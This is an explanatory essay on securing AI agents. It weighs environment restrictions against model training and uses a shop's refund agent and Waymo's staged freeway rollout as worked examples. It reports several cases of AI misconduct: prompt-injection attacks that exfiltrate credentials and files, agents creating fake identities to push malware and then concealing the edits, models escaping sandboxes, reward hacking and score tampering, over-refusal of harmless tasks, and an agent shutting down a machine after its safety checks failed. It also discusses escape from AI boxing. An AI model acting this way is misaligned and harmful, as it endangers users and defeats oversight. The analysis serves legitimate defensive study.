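| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

Restrictions tend to lower performance less for stronger models, which are better at planning ahead. GPT-5.5 lost about five points on AssetOpsBench, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Fable 5's scores on MultiAgentDojo are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because they looked like a security test. On the other 45 tasks, CaMeL reduced its score from 91.1% to 84.4%.

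Most of the failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If a lookup returned something unexpected, an ordinary agent could try another tool, but a CaMeL agent could only follow the steps it had already written. The shop's agent would probably fail less often than these figures suggest, since nearly every refund goes through the same few steps. An agent investigating a server failure, where each clue determines what to look at next, would fail more often.

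These tests ran CaMeL without policies restricting where values can come from, such as the shop's rule about the receiving account. With such policies enabled, other researchers have found a much larger drop in completed tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 tasks with each of two models, because its policies ruled out many of the tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) found that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw's own design, which lets the agent see the result of each action before choosing the next, completed 59.

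*Kairos* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. With its policies enforced, CaMeL let through 0.4% of attacks and completed 37% of tasks while under attack. The Kairos system let through 1.3% and completed 76.5%, but its protection depends partly on the judgement of a second model.

CaMeL's guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. Suppose the shop uses one agent to read complaints and another to make payments. If the first agent's summary of a complaint includes instructions the customer hid there, the payment agent may follow them because it trusts messages from the first agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass untrusted text through a separate channel that the planning model can't read. In their tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and none with the separate channel.

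GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 of the benchmark's attacks without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL prevented no successful attacks and reduced the number of tasks the model completed. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as immunity, because the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that attackers in a public competition made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. All 13 followed some malicious instructions, with attack success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

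### Limits that do not depend on the model's judgement

The best single piece of evidence for restriction is an exercise that Anthropic ran on its own staff in February 2026. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it, as a colleague might. The employee pasted it into Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Most of the prompt described routine setup work, but it included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The researchers ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

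Anthropic's defences against prompt injection rely heavily on what the user wants, and in this case the user had entered the instructions. The company's engineers think a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. They think only the environment could have stopped it, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials file out of Claude's reach.

The 25 runs all used the same prompt, so they show that this trick worked reliably but provide little evidence of how often such tricks work in general. A model that treated any request to send credentials to a stranger as suspicious might well have refused. But blocking the connection would have protected the employee even if neither the model nor the employee noticed the trick.

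People can also inspect a hard limit. The shop's £50 refund cap is a few lines of code, which a programmer can read and test with awkward cases, such as a refund of £50.01 or of 50 Kuwaiti dinars (worth well over £100). Nobody can read a model's parameters and find the rule about refunds. Anthropic has published the code for Claude Code's sandbox so that outsiders can check it.

The cap also stays in place when an attacker keeps trying, whereas repeated attempts to manipulate a model may eventually succeed. On a benchmark of prompt injections, about 0.1% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded, but 5% or 6% of attackers succeeded when they could make 100 attempts and adjust them as they went. Willison objects to products that advertise blocking 95% of attacks because an attacker will look for the other 5%.

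Newer models make this argument less one-sided. In August 2026, Willison discussed tests of Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier checks the agent's commands before they run. An outside firm made 720 attack attempts across 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against three current Claude models. By the rule of three, that result is still consistent with a true success rate of 0.4% on similar attacks, or about 4% if repeated attempts at one scenario count as a single trial.

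Willison was impressed but wanted more independent confirmation. Willison also described an attack that auto mode might miss, in which ordinary-looking setup instructions tell the agent to run a malicious software package. Willison planned to find a productive way to run agents without giving them data or tools that could cause harm.

### What the model cannot know

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that in many cases no amount of training could make a model safe, because the model lacks the information it would need. Their main example is the phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm is in the web page behind the link, and the model writes the email without access to that page. To be sure of never writing a phishing email, the model would have to refuse to write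 any emails.

The forged photos in refund fraud work the same way. A picture of a cracked vase is harmless until someone attaches it to a claim for a vase that arrived intact. An image model can't predict this, but the shop has the delivery record and the customer's past claims.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be placed where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They also think it is easier to find misuse afterwards than to prevent it inside the model, because an investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account, while the model has to decide about each request as it comes.

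Their essay is mainly about people who use a model for harm, and they say its argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. They also accept exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to make because they are harmful whatever anyone does with them. In a reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe argues for relying more on the model itself for safety than they do.

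Their argument supports restriction only where the people setting the limits know more than the model does, as the shop does about refunds. A company that offers a general-purpose chatbot to the public often has little more context than the model, and other parties, such as the victim's email provider, control the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They acknowledge that relying on these defences places a large burden on the rest of society.

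### Approved destinations and home-made parts

Restrictions can fail too, and Anthropic's engineers describe several of their own that did. Claude Cowork could send data only to approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own, which the product needs to work. In January 2026, the security firm Prompt Armor showed that a malicious file in a user's folder could get Claude to upload the user's other files to Anthropic's servers under the attacker's account, where the attacker could collect them. The software that checked outgoing traffic let the files through because the address was approved.

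Anthropic concluded that approving a destination means approving everything that anyone can do there. It now checks both where each request is going and whose account it uses. For the same reason, the shop's allowlist should name operations as well as addresses. The payment provider's address may also accept requests to create payment links or change the shop's bank account, which the refund agent doesn't need to do.

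Willison has collected other cases. Salesforce's list of trusted addresses still included one that had expired, so researchers bought it and used it to receive customer data. Claude's chat product could open only web addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from a page it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name by following one link after another. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following links on pages it had fetched. Each restriction worked as coded, but its designers had overlooked something that it allowed.

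The parts that failed at Anthropic were mostly ones the company had built itself. Its custom traffic filter let the files out, and Claude Code read a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the project, so an attacker's commands could run before the user agreed. The software that runs the company's virtual machines and the widely used tools that isolate its containers all held up, after other people had attacked them for years.

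Anthropic advises being wary of custom parts, but that advice is hard to follow completely. Anthropic's own fix for the Cowork leak was another custom filter, and much of the shop's protection is custom too, including the form, the cap and the list of permitted actions. The shop can at least use the payment provider's built-in limits where they exist and keep its own code short.

Isolation also hides the agent from the people who are supposed to watch it. Many companies install security software on staff computers to detect break-ins, but it can't see inside Cowork's virtual machine because the barrier that contains Claude also blocks that software. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve a record of events afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. The shop can monitor its agent more easily because every refund has to pass through its payment software, where staff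 can watch payments as they happen, though they wouldn't see why the agent made them.

### The authority a useful agent needs

An agent that can't do anything is safe but useless. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body for the leading AI companies, acknowledges that security reduces usability and adds friction for users. Mehta and Agarwal say that the same authority makes an agent both useful and risky. If a person has to approve every step, they are still doing the job, and people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them.

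Supporters of restricting the environment reply that good outer limits let a company give the agent more freedom inside them. Microsoft's agent can run any code in its virtual machine because the code can't reach anything important from there. Anthropic lets Claude Code run unattended inside a tightly closed container. By the same reasoning, the shop can let its agent pay small claims without asking anyone because of the £50 cap.

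Restricting the environment doesn't work when the harmful action and the useful action are the same. Microsoft had an agent whose job included shutting down virtual machines after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent relied on an earlier case in which shutting down was safe, and went ahead with the shutdown. It had permission to shut machines down, so no sandbox or credential check stopped it.

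For now, Microsoft's agent can look at anything it has access to, but a person must approve every change, and deletions are blocked. The team is building a separate guard to let low-risk changes through without approval. It will score each proposed action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence for it is. Restarting a spare test machine might go ahead automatically, while shutting down a critical one would wait for a person. Mehta and Agarwal call this the least settled part of their design. Like a safeguard classifier, a risk score can be wrong about a situation that nobody tested.

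The shop has the same difficulty with the £400 sofa. Its code can check that the customer bought the sofa, that it arrived last week and that nobody has refunded it yet. But no fixed rule can determine whether the tear in the photo happened in the delivery van, so the shop has to keep paying staff to decide or trust a model to do it.

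## The case for improving the model

A shop can pay staff to make judgement calls, such as what to do about a damaged sofa. But a company that wants an agent to negotiate with suppliers or repair its servers will face such decisions all day, and a list of permitted actions won't determine the right choice. People who put model improvement first regard the company's situation as the normal one, and think restriction only postpones the need to find out whether the model has good judgement.

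An improvement to a model also reaches everyone who uses it. The shop's £50 cap does nothing for the florist next door, who has to write another one and may get it wrong. If the supplier trains the model to distrust instructions hidden in a receipt, both shops benefit on the day of the update. (If the training introduces a new weakness, both shops get that too.)

Some of the best-known arguments for improving the model concern superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. These arguments are much weaker when applied to an AI agent that handles refunds. Others concern agents that companies already sell.

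### Bostrom's argument that limits are temporary

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes how engineers usually build trust in a machine by testing it somewhere safe, watching how it behaves, and then giving it more to do. He thought this method could fail with a superintelligence, because one with bad aims would realise that good behaviour leads to release and would behave well until it was released. People would therefore have to limit what the AI can do or shape its goals.

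Restricting an AI poses a dilemma because any channel that makes it useful is also a possible way out. Bostrom pointed out that a computer with no network connection might still send radio signals through the pattern of activity in its circuits. A metal mesh around the machine would block them, but few people would have thought to add one, and there may be other ways out that nobody has thought of. Making the AI less intelligent raises a similar problem. It may still get around its limits if its makers hold it back only a little, but holding it back a lot leaves them with ordinary software, and another project may build the dangerous version.

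Bostrom opened chapter 12 of the book by concluding that capability control is "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure". He wrote that people will have to master motivation selection unless they plan to keep a superintelligence confined forever.

Restricting the refund agent permanently is a good plan. The shop has no reason to lift the restrictions, and a £50 cap could work for twenty years. Bostrom's argument applies to systems that are valuable mainly for doing things that people can neither do nor check.

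Temporary limits may be worth having even for a superintelligence. *Superintelligence 13* says that boxing an AI may only stall it until a less careful project overtakes the careful one. But it suggests this could be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI might be almost as useful as a trustworthy one, or might help people reach a more stable situation. *Option control*, an essay on the EA Forum, says it is worryingly plausible, but not obvious, that only a superintelligence could stop another superintelligence. It concludes that limiting an AI's options deserves study even if people also have to shape its motives.

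Bostrom's argument also creates a problem for model improvement. If good behaviour in tests cannot show that a superintelligence is safe to release, it cannot show that training gave it good motives either. Bostrom did not claim to have a training method that worked. He thought writing out human values in code was hopeless. He also thought that reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by trial and error to earn a score, would probably lead a sophisticated AI to find ways to get the score without doing the job. AI companies now regularly deal with a milder version of that problem.

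### The AI-box experiments

A box with a human guard is only as secure as the guard. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of superintelligence, was tired of hearing people say they would simply refuse to let an AI out. He ran two games by private text chat, playing the AI himself while a doubter played the gatekeeper. Both gatekeepers let him out, although they could refuse for any reason and would have collected $10 in the first game or $20 in the second by holding out. The rules required them to talk for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky did not allow himself to offer real bribes or trick the gatekeeper into releasing him by accident.

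In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky described three further games, which he played after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped.

Three wins in five games is weak evidence of how often a gatekeeper would give in. Even if the players had been a random sample of people, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%. They were volunteers, and in the first two games Yudkowsky picked people who were sure they could not lose. The box was imaginary, so opening it cost the gatekeeper a small sum and harmed nobody. Both sides also agreed to keep the conversations secret, so no one can check what persuaded the gatekeepers who lost or try it on somebody else.

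The AI-box games also differed from a well-run laboratory. One gatekeeper held sole authority, had to keep talking, and could not consult friends, whereas a company could require three people to agree before releasing an AI. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They do show that at least two people who felt certain they would refuse to release the AI were wrong. A superintelligence might be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky, but the games cannot measure that.

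### Agents that already have internet access

A real agent has since tried something similar on a real person. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, published in August 2026, describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project. The code needed a maintainer's approval, so the agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve it. When somebody else pointed out that the code contained malware, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

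The institute had given the agent internet access on purpose, to see what it could do in realistic conditions. In other incidents that summer, a testing contractor had left access open by mistake, and in one case OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment. Transformer wants testers to be more careful but thinks this will not be enough, because models in ordinary use have internet access anyway. Some customers and employees also use versions without the usual safeguards. There may soon be equally capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, retrain and run with no safeguards. Transformer concludes that people must assume powerful models will get the chance to do harm, and that what matters is whether the models take it.

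This argument is about today's agents, and its premise is true of many of them, but not all. A research assistant isn't much use if it cannot read the web, but the refund agent needs to reach only the order database and the payment provider. Access can also be partial. An agent that can read public web pages but cannot post, log in or send messages could not have set up the fake identities.

The incidents also complicate the case for improving the model. The models in the institute's tests had already been through their makers' training, and both makers instruct their models, in published standards, not to deceive people. Transformer takes the incidents as a sign that developers cannot yet stop models from taking such opportunities. That is a good reason to want better models, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how to make them.

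The argument is hardest to rebut for open-weight models. Someone who downloads a model gets the results of its training but none of the filters, logins or spending caps that its maker puts around it. Training is therefore the only protection left, though the user can also retrain the model to behave worse.

### Gwern on tools and agents

Companies also have good commercial reasons to give their systems more freedom. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern compared "tool" AIs, which answer questions and leave people to act on the answers, with agents that act on their own. Gwern expected agents to be both cheaper and more intelligent.

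Requiring human checks slows a system down, because a person is usually the slowest part of any process. If human checks take up half the time of a trading decision, better software can at most double the speed of the decision. The person may also eventually stop contributing anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, human mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided the games.

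The argument from intelligence is that acting helps a system learn and think. An agent can choose which data to study, run an experiment, or look up a fact it lacks. It can also choose to only answer questions, so in principle it can always match a tool. Gwern added the condition that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting helps.

Gwern was right that AI systems would become more like agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that AI companies are trying to make their models act as agents because users want it, and that training models to be more effective also tends to make them more agentic.

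But Gwern's argument is much stronger against human approval than against restrictions in general. Software can check that a refund is below £50 in a fraction of a second, so the cap doesn't slow the agent down, but sending claims to staff does. If staff still handle a fifth of the work, the agent can save at most four fifths of it, however good it becomes. The argument from intelligence favours letting an agent decide what to read and calculate, and the shop can allow a lot of that inside a sandbox. It doesn't extend to letting the agent edit the order records, because that permission wouldn't make the agent cleverer.

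### When safety belongs in the model

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a model often lacks the information to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. In a 2024 reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, O'Keefe argued that some safety measures make sense in the model, and others in the system around it or in the setting where people use it. Choosing between them takes skill, and O'Keefe thought blanket statements ruling out either kind were unhelpful.

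A correction in Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* supports O'Keefe. They originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as something a model could recognise and refuse. A reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the subject consented, so it can refuse such images only by refusing all intimate images. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, and added that many developers do this and that the tradeoff is worthwhile, whereas a model that refused to write any emails would be hard to justify. A model that lacks context can therefore still follow a useful rule, as long as the rule doesn't block too much harmless use.

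Some agents also have the context that a chatbot lacks. The refund agent can look up the delivery record and the customer's past claims, and it could ask for a second photo. The more an agent can look up, the less Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to it. But each record the agent can read is another that an attacker may be able to steal or plant instructions in.

Training can remove a model's abilities as well as shape how it uses them. *Position* (2026), a paper that treats capability control as a separate goal from alignment, covers methods that filter the training data or alter the model's internals so that it cannot do certain things even when someone tries to coax it. These methods would suit knowledge that hardly anyone needs. The obstacles the paper lists are that the same knowledge often serves good and bad purposes, and that a model may be able to combine harmless pieces of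 knowledge into something harmful.

### Training against attacks and ranking instructions

Developers can train a model to resist prompt injection by generating attacks and rewarding the model for ignoring them. For the refund agent, a round of this training might go as follows:

1. The developer sets a routine task with a known right answer, such as a valid £38 refund on order 4417.
2. A second model, the attacker, hides an instruction in something the agent will read, perhaps a line in the receipt that asks it to send £500 to another account.
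3. The agent handles the claim in a simulated shop.
4. A scoring program checks whether the £500 moved and whether the customer got the £38.
5. Training adjusts the agent's parameters to make runs that pass both checks more likely. The attacker scores when the agent falls for the trick, so it keeps looking for new ones.

The check on the £38 matters because an agent could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing everything that looks odd. Claude Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks in the CaMeL tests, possibly because of a similar tendency. The method's main weakness is that the agent practises only on tricks that the attacker finds, and the habit may not carry over to other tricks.

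Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by their source, a ranking often called an instruction hierarchy. The model's maker comes first, then the shop, then the customer. Text in a receipt or a web page has no authority, so the model should treat it only as information. Some training examples include conflicts, such as a receipt that orders the agent to approve a claim, and training rewards the model for following the higher-ranked source. Developers also need to include examples without a conflict, or the model might learn to ignore customers. For instance, if a customer asks for a reply in Spanish and the shop has no rule about languages, the agent should write in Spanish.

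The ranking is still learned behavior, so it doesn't create the enforced boundary between instructions and data that David C found missing. It also doesn't help when the bad instruction comes from someone authorized to instruct the model, as in Anthropic's exercise with the stolen credentials.

### Rewarding a safe stop

An agent that cannot finish a job properly may finish it some other way. Microsoft's agent went ahead with a shutdown after its logging service failed partway through the safety checks. If a training task gives points only for finishing, an agent that stops to report a fault gets the same score as one that fails and causes damage, so trying a shortcut can't lower its score.

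To change this, a developer can include tasks that are broken or impossible and reward the agent for leaving things as they are, saying what went wrong and asking for help. The size of this reward has to be chosen carefully. Suppose finishing properly earns 1 point, failing earns nothing, and an honest stop earns 0.3. The agent then does better by stopping whenever its chance of finishing properly is below 30%. If a stop earned 0.9, the agent would hand almost every awkward claim to staff, and if it earned nothing, the agent would never stop. Shortcuts also have to score badly, so the scoring program has to recognise them.

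Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that agents often look for workarounds when a test's target is offline or the task is impossible. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each challenge is solvable before they start. It also found that training tasks a model can pass only by cheating contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour.

### Removing tasks that reward cheating

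Reward hacking means getting a high score in training or testing in a way the designers did not intend. If a training task, which engineers call an environment, scores the refund agent on how quickly it closes complaints, the agent may learn to close them without reading them. The remedy is to find such environments and fix or delete them before the model learns from them.

In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention one. It had learned this from tasks that did. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to its answers, which earned a reward intended for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version of the model saved before it learned these habits, and changed the tasks.

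By spring, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt the system that runs and reviews them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use and reinstated them only once they were fixed. The faults included reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings, so the share that rewarded cheating was presumably smaller. The new process still lets some bad tasks through, and in some cases human reviewers had dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms.

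Anthropic also trained a model on 80 real tasks that the company knew were open to cheating, then tested it in simulated security incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other simulated systems. It would also tamper with its own scoring and give advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training did not misbehave as much in the security simulations, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

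The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that cheating in training can cause much wider misbehaviour. It is weaker evidence of how much the freeze achieved, because training a model on 80 exploitable tasks is far worse than training it on tasks that are mostly sound. Anthropic suspects that its quality control prevented more serious incidents, and that the faults it missed contributed to the incidents in July, when Claude models got into real computer systems during tests, but it doesn't regard cheating in training as the only cause.

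### Measured resistance to prompt injection

Newer models resist prompt injection better than older ones, but the results vary a lot by task. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark run by Gray Swan, an outside security company. On tests of coding and computer use, the model scored between Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, show more clearly how much the task matters. According to the technology site VentureBeat, all 200 attempted attacks failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded at least once 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. A company that looked only at the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of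 using an agent that clicks through web pages.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar split for GPT-5.6, which rarely failed when an attack came directly through the chat but failed more often when it came through tools or outside content. The refund agent could face both kinds of attack, because customers can write to it and send it receipts.

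Training can also change how often a model exceeds its instructions when no attacker is involved. The security company Socket, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Socket contrasts this with outside evaluations in which Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated attacks on open-source projects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

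### How small failure rates add up

The usual objection to relying on the model is that its defences always miss something, and an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 0.1% per attempt, the attacker has a 9.5% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and a 63% chance within 1,000. Training that cuts the rate tenfold, to 0.01%, lowers the chance for 100 attempts to 1%. The attacker can get back to 9.5% by trying ten times as often, which is easy if the attacker is a program.

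Real attempts don't follow the formula exactly. At Claude Opus 4.7's rate of roughly 0.1% per attempt, the formula gives 9.5% after 100 attempts, but the measured figure was 5% or 6%, even though those attackers could adapt as they went. Rounding could explain the gap, since a true rate of 0.055% would give about 5%. Opus 4.6's results on the computer screen are harder to explain that way. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have passed 78.6% after eight attempts, but they needed 200 to reach it. Some targets were probably easy and others nearly immune, in which case the shop can learn little about its own agent from an average rate.

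Supporters of model improvement reply that restrictions fail too. Anthropic's list of approved addresses let a user's files out, and Salesforce's list included an address that anyone could buy. The tests that led to the July incidents depended on a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access, but a contractor had misconfigured it and left access open. Anthropic admits it had been relying largely on that one layer.

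Anyone who finds a mistake in a restriction can exploit it every time until a programmer corrects the code. Retraining a model against one trick usually makes the trick less likely to work, but doesn't guarantee that it will always fail. A restriction such as the £50 cap also limits the damage when the model fails.

A well-trained model can limit the damage when a restriction fails. In the July tests, the prompts falsely told Claude that it had no internet access, which Anthropic thinks may have led the models to doubt that the systems they reached were real. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead. A model that obeys that instruction will stay off the internet even if someone has left the sandbox open.

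## Doing both in stages, and the view that neither is enough

A company can restrict a model and improve it at the same time, and many people who build AI systems expect to rely less on restrictions as they learn more. They would start with tight limits, study how the model behaves inside them, and loosen one limit at a time. Loosening a limit after gathering evidence for that purpose is evidence-based widening. It is erosion if the shop raises its £50 cap to £100 because staff are busy, with no new evidence that the agent can handle larger claims.

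Other people think neither remedy is enough, even in combination, because both protect the public only from companies that choose to use them.

### Raising the shop's cap from £50 to £100

Done properly, the change to the cap would go like this:

1. The shop writes down the permitted conditions. The agent may pay claims of up to £50 that arrive on the form, and staff handle the rest.
2. Staff check a sample of the agent's payments for a few months and record every mistake.
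3. The shop sets a pass mark for the next condition. It will raise the cap if the agent judges 600 claims between £50 and £100 without an error.
4. The agent recommends a decision on each of those claims, while staff still make the payments.
5. If the agent passes, the shop raises the cap, perhaps for a tenth of customers at first.
6. Staff keep checking a sample and compare the error rate with the one in the trial.
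7. The shop keeps the power to put the cap back to £50 the same day.

The shop can use its costs to set the pass mark. By the rule of three, 600 claims without a mistake put the error rate below 0.5%, with 95% confidence. A mistake costs at most £100, so the average loss is at most 50p a claim. If it costs £2 for staff to handle a claim, the shop saves money even at a 0.5% error rate.

Choosing the number beforehand matters because the shop wants the agent to pass. An agent that gets 0.5% of claims wrong has about a 5% chance of handling 600 in a row without a mistake. If the shop restarts the count after every mistake and stops at the first run of 600 without one, both that agent and a worse one will eventually pass.

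The last two steps are there because fraudsters will react to the new limit, perhaps by sending claims for £95. The power to reverse the change is also easy to lose without noticing. If the shop lets go of the staff who handled those claims, it can still change the setting back, but nobody will be there to handle the claims.

Aviation regulators expanded the routes open to twin-engine airliners in much this way, and Anthropic is releasing Claude Mythos in stages. The best-documented current example comes from a taxi company.

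### How Waymo reached the freeways

Waymo runs driverless taxis. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company approves a new version of its driving software. Reviewers apply twelve criteria. One compares the predicted crash rate with that of human drivers. Another tests the software in simulated conflicts caused by other road users and compares the results with a benchmark, such as a model of a sober, attentive driver. Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each round of evaluation. The experts in charge of each method recommend the targets, a committee of senior managers reviews them, and a safety board approves them.

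The board also decides how to release the new software. It can exclude a condition such as denser fog, spread the software across the fleet gradually, and cap the total miles the fleet may drive. It can divide those miles unevenly between cities, because one may have heavier rain than another. Like the shop's £20,000 worst case, the mileage cap limits how much harm an unknown fault can do before somebody finds it. After the release, a monitoring team can suspend all or part of the service.

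Favarò and colleagues all work for Waymo, and they don't publish the targets. Outsiders therefore know that Waymo has a procedure for setting its targets in advance, but not how demanding those targets are.

For years Waymo kept its passengers off freeways, which could make trips much slower. Lee (2025), in *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service*, describes a 2023 race across Phoenix in which a Tesla covered 21 miles by freeway in about 26 minutes, while a Waymo on ordinary streets took nearly 55.

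Waymo's *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024) reports that the company's cars and trucks had driven millions of freeway miles with a specialist on board. Waymo then began freeway trips without the specialist in Phoenix, for its employees only. Almost two years later, *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) announced freeway trips for some members of the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area.

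California also requires two regulators to agree before Waymo can carry paying passengers in a new area. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a much larger operating area in November 2025. Waymo then asked the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), in *Advice Letter 0004*, to approve a matching passenger safety plan, and the commission did so in August 2026 (CPUC, 2026). The next month, Waymo began opening San Diego, Denver and Tampa to the public, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

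### Two retreats in one year

Waymo has since had to withdraw freeway service twice. Curry (2026) reports in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* that the company's cars had 13 incidents in freeway construction zones in April and May 2026. Waymo stopped freeway trips in May. A day earlier, it had suspended all service in four southern cities because of extreme weather, after some of its cars drove into floodwater (SFist, 2026). The company changed its software and gradually resumed freeway trips starting in late July.

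On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes a video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a spokesperson said the cars had kept entering zones where people were working, despite the fixes made after May. The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

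The DMV's power to withdraw permission worked well here. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no car hit anything on Route 101. The DMV could remove freeways without affecting city streets because they are separate conditions in the permit. Its order applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

The decision to reopen in July looks much worse. Waymo knew which situation had caused the trouble, had changed the software to handle it, and presumably thought the evidence was good enough. But construction crews put cones, trucks and signs in a different place every time, so handling many closures correctly is only limited evidence that the software will handle the next one. If regulators had asked in May for a numerical pass mark on construction zones, they might have caught the problem before the workers on Route 101 did.

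### What 270 million miles can show

Waymo published safety figures in September 2026 covering more than 270 million driverless miles through June. Compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The company counts crashes regardless of fault and takes them from reports that federal rules require, so other researchers can repeat the analysis.

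These figures are strong evidence about city streets but very weak evidence about freeways, because the human crash rates in the comparison exclude freeways. Even if freeways had been included, the incidents of early November would not have changed the figures, because driving through a work zone without hitting anyone doesn't count as a crash.

More severe crashes are rarer, which makes it harder to measure how much they have fallen. Waymo's more detailed figures, up to March 2026, show 47 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94%, which implies about three crashes instead of 50. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 99%. Waymo's total of 270 million miles is close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock said a fleet must drive without a death to show that it is no worse than people. But Waymo puts deaths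 and serious injuries in one category, so its headline figure doesn't show how its death rate compares with that of human drivers.

Waymo's injury crash rate was 90% lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco and 62% lower in Los Angeles. Most of that difference is because human drivers crash three times as often per mile in the parts of San Francisco that Waymo serves as they do in Los Angeles, while Waymo's rates in the two cities are similar. The reduction varies more by type of crash, from 96% for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections to only 48% for rear-end injury crashes.

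In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says that Waymo's software and cars keep changing, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that older versions drove. The shop has the same problem with monthly model updates. However, police never hear about many human crashes. Waymo corrects for this in its figure for all injuries but not in its figure for serious injuries, so that figure may understate its advantage.

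### Tesla keeps the driver and opens the roads

Tesla has loosened its limits in a different order from Waymo, which removed the driver and restricted the roads. Tesla lets owners use its driving software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), on most roads in the countries that allow it, but they have to watch and be ready to take over. Su Yang's Tencent News article *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (2026) puts active subscriptions at 1.74 million, up 67% in a year.

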